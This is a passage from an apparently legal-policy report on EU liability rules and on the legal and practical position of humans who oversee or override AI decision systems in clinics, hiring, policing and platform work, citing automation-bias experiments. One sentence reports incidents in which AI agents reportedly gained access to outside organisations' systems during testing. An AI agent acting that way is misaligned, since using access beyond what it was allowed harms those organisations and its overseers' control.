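Under the treatment contract, the clinic is responsible for the nurse's fault as if it were its own. In tort, the clinic is not liable under section 831 if it proves that it selected and supervised the nurse carefully, or that the injury would have happened anyway. The training records that a clinic keeps to comply with Article 26(2) would help it prove that it took this care. But the defence does not apply to the contractual claim, which most patients also have. French tort law is stricter, because employers cannot avoid liability under article 1242 of the Civil Code by showing that they chose their staff well.

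A patient can therefore usually claim from the clinic whether the nurse's mistake was to follow the software or to override it.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier. A patient may be able to show that a clinic misused its software and that a wrong output injured her, but not that the misuse led to the wrong output. Article 4 of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have required courts to presume this link if:

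- the defendant was at fault because it had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one;
- the claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, led to the damage.

Under Article 4(3), claimants could have met the first condition by proving that the deployer of a high-risk system had not used or monitored it according to the instructions, had not suspended it when it should have, or had fed it irrelevant data. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) mention the operator of a delivery drone who ignores the instructions of use. The deployer could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by proving that something else had caused the damage. The presumption would not have applied if the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and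 expertise to prove the link.

Article 3 would have let courts order providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit started. A patient suing only the provider could have obtained the clinic's logs this way, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the provider.

The presumption would have helped claimants less in disputes about human oversight, because it linked the fault to the software's output. Using software meant for adults on a child can easily produce a wrong grade, so the presumption would have covered that case. But when a clinic skips the second nurse's review, the software has already produced its grade, so the omission cannot have influenced the grade.

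The redraft from the Council of the EU also kept a statement in its preamble that the directive was not meant to cover damage from a human assessment and a human act or omission if the system had only supplied information or advice that the person took into account. The drafters reasoned that such cases are no harder to prove than cases without AI. This exclusion clearly covers a nurse who considers the grade and rejects it, and it probably covers one who considers it and agrees. The directive would have mattered most where the software sorted patients automatically, or where nurses approved its grades without thinking.

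#### Withdrawal and new calls

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme on 11 February 2025, on the grounds that no agreement was foreseeable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that there is still no successor. The proposal had faced doubts from the start. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2023) reported that academics and interest groups questioned whether it would work, whether it fitted the AI Act and national law, and whether it would harm innovation.

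Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake and argued that it would leave legal uncertainty that benefits large technology companies. The Product Liability Directive already contains disclosure duties and presumptions, which the Commission could cite in reply, but they do not help a patient whose claim is against the clinic.

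The debate resumed in October 2026, after incidents in which AI agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in a Tech Policy Press interview that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). He named Voss, Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak. They argued that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents.

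The critics have a point about testing. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a model still being tested may not have reached either stage. But a law written for incidents during testing would help the patient in a dispute with a clinic only if it also covered deployers and the decisions people make with a system's advice.

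### Contracts and recourse

After the patient receives compensation, the clinic and the provider may dispute who bears the cost. The Product Liability Directive gives a right of recourse only among manufacturers, importers and other companies in the supply chain, so an ordinary clinic needs to rely on a contract or national law to recover money from the provider.

In Germany, when two parties are liable for the same injury, the patient can demand the whole amount from either of them, and the two then divide it according to their responsibility. If the clinic has paid €200,000 and a court attributes three quarters of the injury to a software defect and one quarter to the nurse's inattention, the clinic can recover €150,000 from the provider.

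The contract may change that result. If the provider validly caps its liability to the clinic at one year's licence fee, say €40,000, the clinic would bear €160,000 of the €200,000. German courts also review standard terms in contracts between businesses, so a cap in those terms is easier to challenge than one the parties negotiated.

A provider may also promise to cover the clinic's losses only if the clinic has followed the instructions. If that clause is broadly worded, the clinic could lose its cover for skipping a software update, even if the update had nothing to do with the injury. The clinic can negotiate a clause that removes the cover only if departing from the instructions caused the damage. It can also have the contract state that overriding an output is not a departure from the instructions.

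Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, expects that until late 2027 contracts will determine whether human oversight is real. A customer cannot tell from an output whether a competent person oversaw it. A firm that sells such oversight can make its claim credible by promising to pay a large enough sum if the oversight fails. If a failure costs the customer €100,000 and the customer can prove only half of all failures, a promise of €100,000 pays an average of €50,000 per failure. Full compensation on average therefore requires a promise of €200,000.

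That is twice the actual loss, and some courts may refuse to enforce it. English courts reject an agreed sum only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, while Austrian courts can reduce the sum. German courts cannot reduce a contractual penalty that a merchant has promised in the course of business. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised maintaining professional skill as a legitimate interest, so it is uncertain whether English courts would enforce such a promise.

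### One patient, four outcomes

In this invented case, German law applies, the triage software was sold after 9 December 2026, and the AI Act's high-risk rules are in force. A woman having a heart attack arrives at the clinic with jaw pain and nausea. The software can grade her as "see at once" or "can wait", and the nurse can follow or override the grade.

| What happens | Whom can she sue? | On what ground? | What must she prove? |
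| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The software grades her "see at once" and the nurse follows | Nobody with any prospect of success | None | The triage caused her no injury |
| The software grades her "can wait" and the nurse follows | The provider and the clinic | Product liability against the provider; treatment contract and negligence against the clinic | A defect that caused the injury; a careless assessment that caused it |
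| The software grades her "see at once" and the nurse overrides | The clinic | Treatment contract and negligence | A careless assessment that caused the injury |
| The software grades her "can wait" and the nurse overrides | Nobody with any prospect of success | None | The triage caused her no injury |

When the nurse follows a wrong grade, the woman's best claim against the provider may be that it never tested the software properly on women. If she proves that the provider breached the AI Act's rules on data or accuracy, the court presumes that the software was defective. Against the clinic, she needs a medical expert to confirm that jaw pain and nausea called for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If nobody made one, the court can presume that the omission caused her injury, provided that the recording would probably have shown the heart attack and that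 ignoring such a result would have been a gross error. She can win against the provider, the clinic or both.

Overriding a correct grade does not by itself prove that the nurse was negligent. The court has to judge the decision by what the nurse could know at the time, which includes the grade. The clinic has a good defence if the nurse took an electrocardiogram, found nothing unusual and recorded the result, but almost none if the nurse changed the grade because the waiting room was full. The provider is normally not liable, because its product worked. But if the software grades 60 of every 100 patients "see at once", nurses will soon stop believing it, and the woman could argue that the constant false alarms are a defect.

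The clinic can share the cost with the provider if its nurse wrongly follows defective software, but it usually pays alone if the nurse wrongly overrides sound software. This gives a cautious clinic a financial reason to discourage overrides, although it would also have to pay for injuries that an override could have prevented.

Even when the nurse's decision saves the woman, another patient may have had to wait longer. If his condition worsened in the meantime, he can sue the clinic, but he must show that putting the woman first was careless, which it was not.

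Correct overrides can also count against the clinic. Suppose nurses keep correcting low grades for women with the same symptoms, but the clinic keeps using the software even though Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use. If the next nurse accepts the same wrong grade for another woman, that woman's lawyer can use the earlier overrides as evidence that the clinic knew about the problem.

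## What does the person who overrules the system personally risk?

An overseer who overrules the system risks a lawsuit by someone who suffered harm, discipline by the employer and, in serious cases, a criminal investigation. The AI Act does not protect a recruiter or nurse from any of these merely because they were overseeing an AI system. They do not risk a fine under the Act, because its penalties apply to operators, not their employees. Another EU law protects overseers' jobs, but only at digital labour platforms such as delivery apps, and most member states missed the deadline for adopting it.

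### Can the injured person sue the overseer?

A patient injured by careless triage will normally sue the clinic, which is liable for its staff and is more likely to be able to pay. But German tort law also lets the patient sue the nurse personally.

German labour courts limit how much of the damage an employee has to bear. The nurse owes the clinic nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and normally the full amount for gross negligence or intent. If the patient sues her directly, she can require the clinic to pay any damages above her share. A nurse who examines the patient, misreads an ambiguous symptom and overrides a correct grade therefore risks little of her own money. She risks much more if she changes the grade without looking at the patient.

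Criminal law has no such limits. Negligently injuring someone is an offence in Germany, and an employer cannot take over an employee's conviction. Prosecutors could charge a nurse for carelessly following the software or for carelessly overriding it.

A civil court should judge the nurse by the care she took, whether or not she agreed with the software. But experiments suggest that whether someone agreed with the machine does affect how people judge them.

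### How people judge a doctor who rejects AI advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on potential jurors in the United States. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks and other exclusions. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A fully approved AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose.

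The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They analysed the answers of 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The lay participants imagined being jurors, and the physicians imagined being medical experts in the case. All had to assume that the doctor's decision had caused the harm.

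| Dose given | AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The 2026 paper prints the physicians' average for following the high-dose advice as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

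In all four groups, the doctor who gave the high dose after the AI advised the standard one got the lowest rating. That doctor departed from both the AI and normal medical practice, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows the effect of the disagreement more clearly. In 2020, US adults rated doctors 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whether they gave the standard or the high dose. Normal practice mattered less, since among doctors who followed the AI, those who gave the standard dose were rated only 0.68 points higher than those who gave the high dose.

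The 2023 US result has the same pattern, but the penalty for disagreeing with the AI is only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, which is fair for the pattern. The smaller penalty does not show that Americans became more tolerant of overrides in three years, because the two studies used different survey panels and slightly different questions.

If the AI recommends standard care, a doctor is clearly safer accepting the advice. If it recommends something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care does not clearly protect the doctor. Before these experiments, some legal scholars had expected that it would, because malpractice law traditionally favours standard care.

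Both papers present their results as good news for medical AI, because fear of liability need not stop doctors from using its advice. The results are less encouraging for human oversight, because when a decision turns out badly, a doctor who followed the system often looks more reasonable than one who gave the same treatment against its advice.

Overriding the AI can still lower a doctor's legal risk, as Tobia and colleagues point out, because a good override can prevent the harm that leads to a lawsuit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a court would find a doctor liable in 40% of harmful cases after following the AI and in 50% after overriding it. If following the AI harms ten patients and overriding it harms five, the doctor can expect four findings of liability from following it and 2.5 from overriding it. A doctor with good reason to think the output is wrong is therefore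 still better off rejecting it.

### Do American jurors tell us anything about European courts?

The American results apply to Germany more in direction than in size. In the United States, lay jurors commonly decide whether a doctor was negligent, after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, professional judges decide, and they usually rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. The German physicians in the 2026 study are therefore a better guide to a German trial than any sample of jurors.

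These physicians were more lenient overall, but they too gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. They rated the high dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose the difference was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. A nurse or doctor who overrides the software to follow normal professional practice may therefore have little to fear from a German expert. Someone who rejects standard advice in favour of something unusual is in a worse position, but would have had to justify that choice even without AI.

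The physicians in the sample worked at four university hospitals and may have had little experience writing opinions for courts. They also did not see medical records or question the doctor. Neither experiment varied the doctor's reasons for rejecting the advice, so neither shows how much a careful note in the file would help. In a real case, that note could matter more than the disagreement itself, especially in Germany, where gaps in the medical record count against the clinic.

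Both experiments also used the same cancer case. A labour court reviewing a rejected job application looks for discrimination, not a departure from medical practice, and may care much less whether the recruiter agreed with the software. Applying the 0.42 or 0.76 points to hiring would therefore be a mistake.

Professionals' expectations of liability may affect their behaviour before any court rules. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, found physicians wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from an AI's recommendation. They did not think agreeing with the AI would protect them either. One said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault".

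### The moral crumple zone

Radiologists have similar worries. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system caused a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the outcome that the first group expects a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

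*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed the idea from several well-known accidents and their press coverage, including the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had long done most of the flying for them, which left them poorly prepared to take over in an emergency. A few prominent accidents can show that blame sometimes shifts to human operators like this, but not how often.

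The Act fines the provider for a system that people cannot oversee, and the deployer for appointing an overseer who lacks training, authority or support. If a clinic gives a nurse twenty seconds per patient and she accepts a wrong grade from the system, an authority can treat the workload as the clinic's breach. Under product liability law, the provider of defective software cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the nurse's inattention. The organisations therefore bear most of the formal responsibility, and Elish's concern applies less here than it would under a law that only required a human to sign off each decision.

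But the same rules also give the employer someone to blame. An employer facing a fine can argue that it chose a competent recruiter, trained her and gave her full authority, and that the mistake was hers. Article 99(7) leaves room for this argument because the authority deciding the fine must consider how far the employer was responsible, given the measures it took. Better paperwork on oversight therefore makes the recruiter look more responsible. An authority should check her working conditions as well as her training certificates.

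Records can have a similar effect. Software that logs a user name for every override, but no reason for accepting an output, makes overrides easier to trace than mistaken agreement. The Act itself requires names in one case. Under Article 12, the logs of remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits an overseer who follows a wrong output better than one who overrides a correct one, because the follower may have had little practical control. The overrider made a decision that changed the result, so blaming them for deciding carelessly is ordinary responsibility. They become a moral crumple zone if the employer or provider created the conditions for the mistake, for example with software that raises so many false alarms that nurses learn to dismiss the correct ones.

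### What can the employer do about an override?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly forbids an employer from disciplining an overseer for overriding the system. The Commission deleted wording on negative consequences in 2021, and nothing has replaced it. Even if an employer breaches Article 26(2) by punishing every override, the Act gives the recruiter no personal remedy.

A recruiter who overrules the system has to rely for protection on employment law, which continues to apply alongside the Act. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) notes that employers in most EU countries need a valid ground for dismissal. If the recruiter honestly used a power that was part of her job, she has a good defence to a charge of misconduct. The employer's case is stronger if she ignored a lawful procedure, such as a requirement to record her reasons,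 or kept making careless decisions.

In Germany, the main law against unfair dismissal generally applies only after six months in the job and in businesses with more than ten employees. Because it concerns dismissal, it does little for a recruiter who is passed over for promotion or whose fixed-term contract is not renewed. Employers rarely give "too many overrides" as the reason for such decisions. They can cite slow work instead, since reading applications that the software ranked low takes time.

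Discrimination law can offer more protection. Section 16 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act forbids employers to penalise employees who refuse to carry out a discriminatory instruction. If an employer tells a recruiter to reject everyone below tenth place, and the ranking unlawfully disadvantages women, she may refuse. To challenge a penalty, she has to show facts that suggest the employer imposed it because she refused. The employer must then prove that it did not.

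In *Hakelbracht* (2019), the CJEU held that EU law on equal treatment of women and men protects employees who support a victim of discrimination, even informally. The manager of a Belgian shop had wanted to hire a pregnant applicant. The company refused because of the pregnancy, the manager objected that this was illegal, and the company later dismissed the manager. A recruiter who moves a woman up an AI system's ranking and tells the employer that the ranking discriminates could rely on the same principle. If the recruiter gives no reason for the change, it will be hard to show that the employer punished her for opposing discrimination.

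None of this helps someone who overrides the system for reasons unrelated to discrimination. A recruiter may think, for example, that the software undervalues work experience in small companies. Even if she is right, no equality law protects her for acting on that view.

### An override is not a report

The Act does protect people who report breaches of it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 has extended the EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to these reports. The directive forbids dismissal, demotion, poor appraisals and other retaliation against people who report a breach they learned of through their work. They are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true.

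They must also report in one of the ways the directive recognises. A recruiter can use her employer's internal reporting channel, which companies with 50 or more workers must normally have, or go directly to a competent authority. She may make the matter public only in limited circumstances, for example if an authority has failed to act in time. If she reports a breach and then suffers a disadvantage at work, a court presumes that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves that it had other, justified grounds.

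The Whistleblower Directive does not apply if the employer reprimands the recruiter for moving an applicant from 212th place onto the shortlist. The recruiter has changed a decision without reporting a breach, and there may be no breach to report, since even a system that complies fully with the Act makes mistakes.

Suppose she then uses the internal channel to report that managers punish every override, so that nobody has the authority required by Article 26(2). That is a report of a suspected breach, so the employer may not punish her for it. The earlier reprimand still stands, and the employer can discipline her for later overrides if it proves that the discipline is unrelated to the report. That may be hard to prove if it tolerated such overrides before the report.

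Reporting a pattern of errors that may endanger applicants' rights can also trigger the employer's duty to suspend the system under Article 26(5). If a recruiter only corrects the errors one by one, her employer can say that nobody told it about them.

Until December 2027, this route is of limited use for reporting breaches of the oversight duties, because Article 26 does not yet bind the employer. But the Whistleblower Directive already covers reports about data protection, so the recruiter could report today that the software rejects applicants without any real human involvement.

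### Delivery platforms have a stricter rule

The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) is meant to give overseers at digital labour platforms the protection that the AI Act lacks. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 10 (text on EUR-Lex) requires platforms to oversee the decisions that these systems take or support, and to evaluate their effects on workers at least every two years.

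Like Article 26(2) of the AI Act, Article 10(2) of the directive requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. The directive specifies that this includes the authority to override automated decisions. It also gives overseers "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

Suppose a delivery app recommends closing a courier's account because he refused too many orders, but an employee of the platform keeps it open after learning that he had been ill. Under Article 10(2), the platform may not dismiss, warn or otherwise penalise her for that decision, even if it was wrong. The protection presumably does not cover an employee who reopens accounts in return for bribes, since taking bribes is not an exercise of her functions. But the text does not specify when a poor decision becomes an abuse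 of the role, so national law and the courts must decide.

A recruiter at the same company does not have this protection when she overrides a ranking of applicants for an office job, because Article 10 covers only decisions about people who work through the platform.

The protection is also limited because an employee dismissed for overriding the system may have to prove that the override was the reason, unless national law helps her. Article 23 of the directive shifts the burden of proof to the platform when someone shows facts suggesting that it dismissed them for exercising their rights. But this article, like the right to compensation in Article 18, covers people who perform platform work, such as couriers. It does not mention the office employee who oversees the system.

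The fine for a platform that dismisses an overseer for protecting a courier is also uncertain. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the directive on data protection matters, with fines up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Such a dismissal undermines the oversight, but it is much less clear whether the dismissal itself is a data protection matter. If it is not, the penalty depends on national rules.

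#### Most countries have not adopted it

Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) later put the number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

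By late September, Germany had not published a draft law implementing the Platform Work Directive, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Its upper house, the Bundesrat, asked the federal government on 25 September to present a bill. The labour ministry did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, so the eventual German law is unlikely to help recruiters or nurses.

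*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that on deadline day the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to court. In the meantime, an overseer at a private platform in Germany cannot rely on Article 10(2) against her employer.

### Could the protection spread to other workplaces?

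The directive shows that EU law can protect overseers against their own employers. It is based on the Treaty's provisions on working conditions and data protection, so it avoids the limits that Article 114 places on the AI Act in employment matters. A general rule protecting overseers would therefore fit more easily into an employment law than into another amendment of the AI Act.

The European Parliament has asked for new rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. Its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) passed on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'*, the centre-right EPP group got the word "legislative" removed, so Parliament asked only for a "proposal" rather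 than a "legislative proposal".

Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported that the Commission's formal reply of 10 March 2026 did not commit it to a law. By July, the Commission had made algorithmic management one of five priorities for a planned employment law and promised a proposal later in the year (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Trade unions and employers' organisations had until 28 September to respond to the consultation.

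In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the Quality Jobs Act to give workers in all sectors an enforceable right to independent human review. They also want employers to be required to suspend harmful systems and to remain responsible when an outside vendor supplies the software. They cite an EU survey from October in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among the current uses.

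Overseers can be subject to performance monitoring too. An employer that measures recruiters by applications processed per hour penalises those who stop to question a ranking, even if no manager has decided to punish overrides. A right to independent review also does little for an applicant or courier if the reviewer's own appraisal depends on agreeing with the software.

The Commission is due to present the bill on 15 December 2026. *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 9 December that leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities, with exceptions. Member states would also have to ensure that employers use algorithmic management proportionately. Neither provision would protect a recruiter who departs from an AI system's ranking. The text can still change before the Commission adopts it.

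Most of the gap would close if the protection in Article 10(2) covered overseers at every employer that must appoint them under the AI Act. The rule should also make the employer prove its reasons for any adverse treatment, as the Whistleblower Directive does, because a recruiter can rarely show why she lost a promotion. Limiting the protection to overrides made in good faith, with a recorded reason, would answer much of employers' fair objection to shielding careless or dishonest decisions.

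## Do people who can override a system do so, and do they do it well?

In two Spanish public systems with published figures, officials departed from the software's rating in about one case in twenty. That low rate could reflect blind trust, or a good system that gives people few reasons to disagree. Experiments are more informative because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. They show that people with the power to override a system accept many wrong outputs. People also reject correct outputs, sometimes so often that the system would have made better decisions alone.

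### How often officials depart from the score

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked a woman will attack her again. An officer answers questions about the attack, the attacker and the victim, and a formula turns the answers into a risk score, which the officer can raise by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure and concludes that the system, not the police, determines how much protection a woman gets.

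Accepting a wrong score can have fatal consequences. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. The man held in the case left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. According to the same report, the system has reduced repeat attacks overall.

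Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff consider its ratings when they deal with parole and temporary leave. Psychologists, social workers and others enter a prisoner's risk factors, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether the rating fits. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that the validators agree with the algorithm in 95% of cases, "if not more". The figure is his estimate rather than a published count.

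In Poland, the rules discouraged clerks from overriding a profiling tool that job centres used from 2014 to 2019. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, describes the tool as a way to measure people's employability and allocate help. It placed 2% of unemployed people in the first of three profiles, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, which also notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile. People in the third group lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal against their profile, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Under such rules, a low override rate would be weak evidence that clerks trusted the software.

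### Why a low override rate does not prove deference

Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An attentive overseer who corrects all 50 errors and changes nothing else accepts 95% of the outputs and leaves no errors. A careless overseer who changes 50 outputs at random also accepts 95%, but on average corrects two or three errors and spoils 47 or 48 correct outputs, which leaves about 95 errors.

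The 95% figure is therefore not enough to support Eticas Foundation's conclusion about VioGén. We would also need to know how often the automatic score was wrong, and whether officers raised it in those cases or in others.

The accuracy figures for RisCanvi make it hard to explain the validators' agreement by the quality of the ratings. According to an official 2014 report cited by AlgorithmWatch, the software had rated 77% of the people who later reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43% of those who did not (a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%). *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the system by Dribia Data Research, counted only a high rating as a warning. By that measure, the full version of RisCanvi missed 81% of the people who reoffended and wrongly flagged 6% of those who did not.

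Even so, the validators may not have been deferring to the software. Nobody can tell at the time of an assessment who will reoffend in the following years, so a rating that turns out wrong may have looked right to a careful psychologist. Some agreement is also to be expected because the software calculates the rating from what staff entered. A social worker who thinks a prisoner has made progress can record that progress and may never need to dispute the result.

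An override count that includes only rejected recommendations misses other ways people work around a system. The Polish tool had a question about the main obstacle to finding work, with 22 possible answers, so a clerk who expected an unfair profile could have chosen a different answer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study at Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, describes recruiters who can skip the AI's recommended candidates, or check them and then add others from a manual search.

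Fear of blame may also lead people to follow a score. In *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) argues that a Spanish official who contradicts VioGén or RisCanvi must justify the decision in detail and bears the blame alone if it goes wrong, while an official who follows a wrong score can blame the protocol for the harm. This fits the experiments in which lay people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI system's advice. But Martínez Cristóbal reasons from theory, audits and legal documents, and does not measure what officials fear.

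Fear of blame probably also affects overrides differently in the two systems. A police officer who raises a VioGén score risks little blame if no attack follows, but a psychologist who lowers a prisoner's rating risks much more if the prisoner reoffends, and so has a reason to leave a high rating unchanged.

### What people do when the system is wrong

Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues as an example of people failing to resist automation bias. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in the same 200 scans twice, once with an AI system's suggestions and once without, with a two-week break in between. Half used the AI first. With the AI, they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those errors (45.5%), the AI's suggestion was wrong and the clinician read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation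 bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the errors that the clinicians made when using the AI, not a share of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong about a scan that they had read correctly alone, they accepted its answer about a quarter of the time. The AI also prevented far more errors than it caused, since the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The errors it caused made up a large share of the total partly because so few others were left.

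Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. Yet the clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that it had misled them. An overseer can evidently know about automation bias and still fail to notice it in their own decisions.

Doctors accepted wrong computer readings long before current AI systems existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. One in ten patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

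In another experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions had a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced ones did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. (This 45.5% has nothing to do with the one in the knee study.)

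The experiment shows that even very experienced people can abandon a judgement they would have got right. It does not show how many mistakes radiologists make in a hospital, because the product was fictitious and the researchers chose how often it was wrong. Bauer argues that people become less able to override a system precisely when it is good. The ten correct suggestions at the start imitate such a system, but the published figures do not separate their effect from the effect of the wrong suggestions.

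In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same in practice, the AI would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who gained 13 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. Most useful systems are right far more often than that. An organisation may therefore gain from a system even though its overseers are poor at catching its errors.

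Explanations do not reliably stop people from following bad AI recommendations. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received predictions from a systematically biased AI. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% without explanations and was 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe their own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even though they had received an explanation of how the algorithm worked and had used it over several rounds.

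The same article mentions successes, such as child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. People can catch a system's errors, but giving them an explanation and a way to override the system does not ensure that they will.

### Following the advice one already agrees with

Overseers may also accept advice selectively, which researchers call selective adherence. For example, an HR manager who prefers younger applicants might accept a ranking that favours them and override one that does not. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found selective adherence, including Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study of public-sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues, who worked mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, then tested how oversight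 affects discrimination in hiring and lending.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. They then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. An HR professional earned more if the person hired had done more sums correctly, and a banker earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

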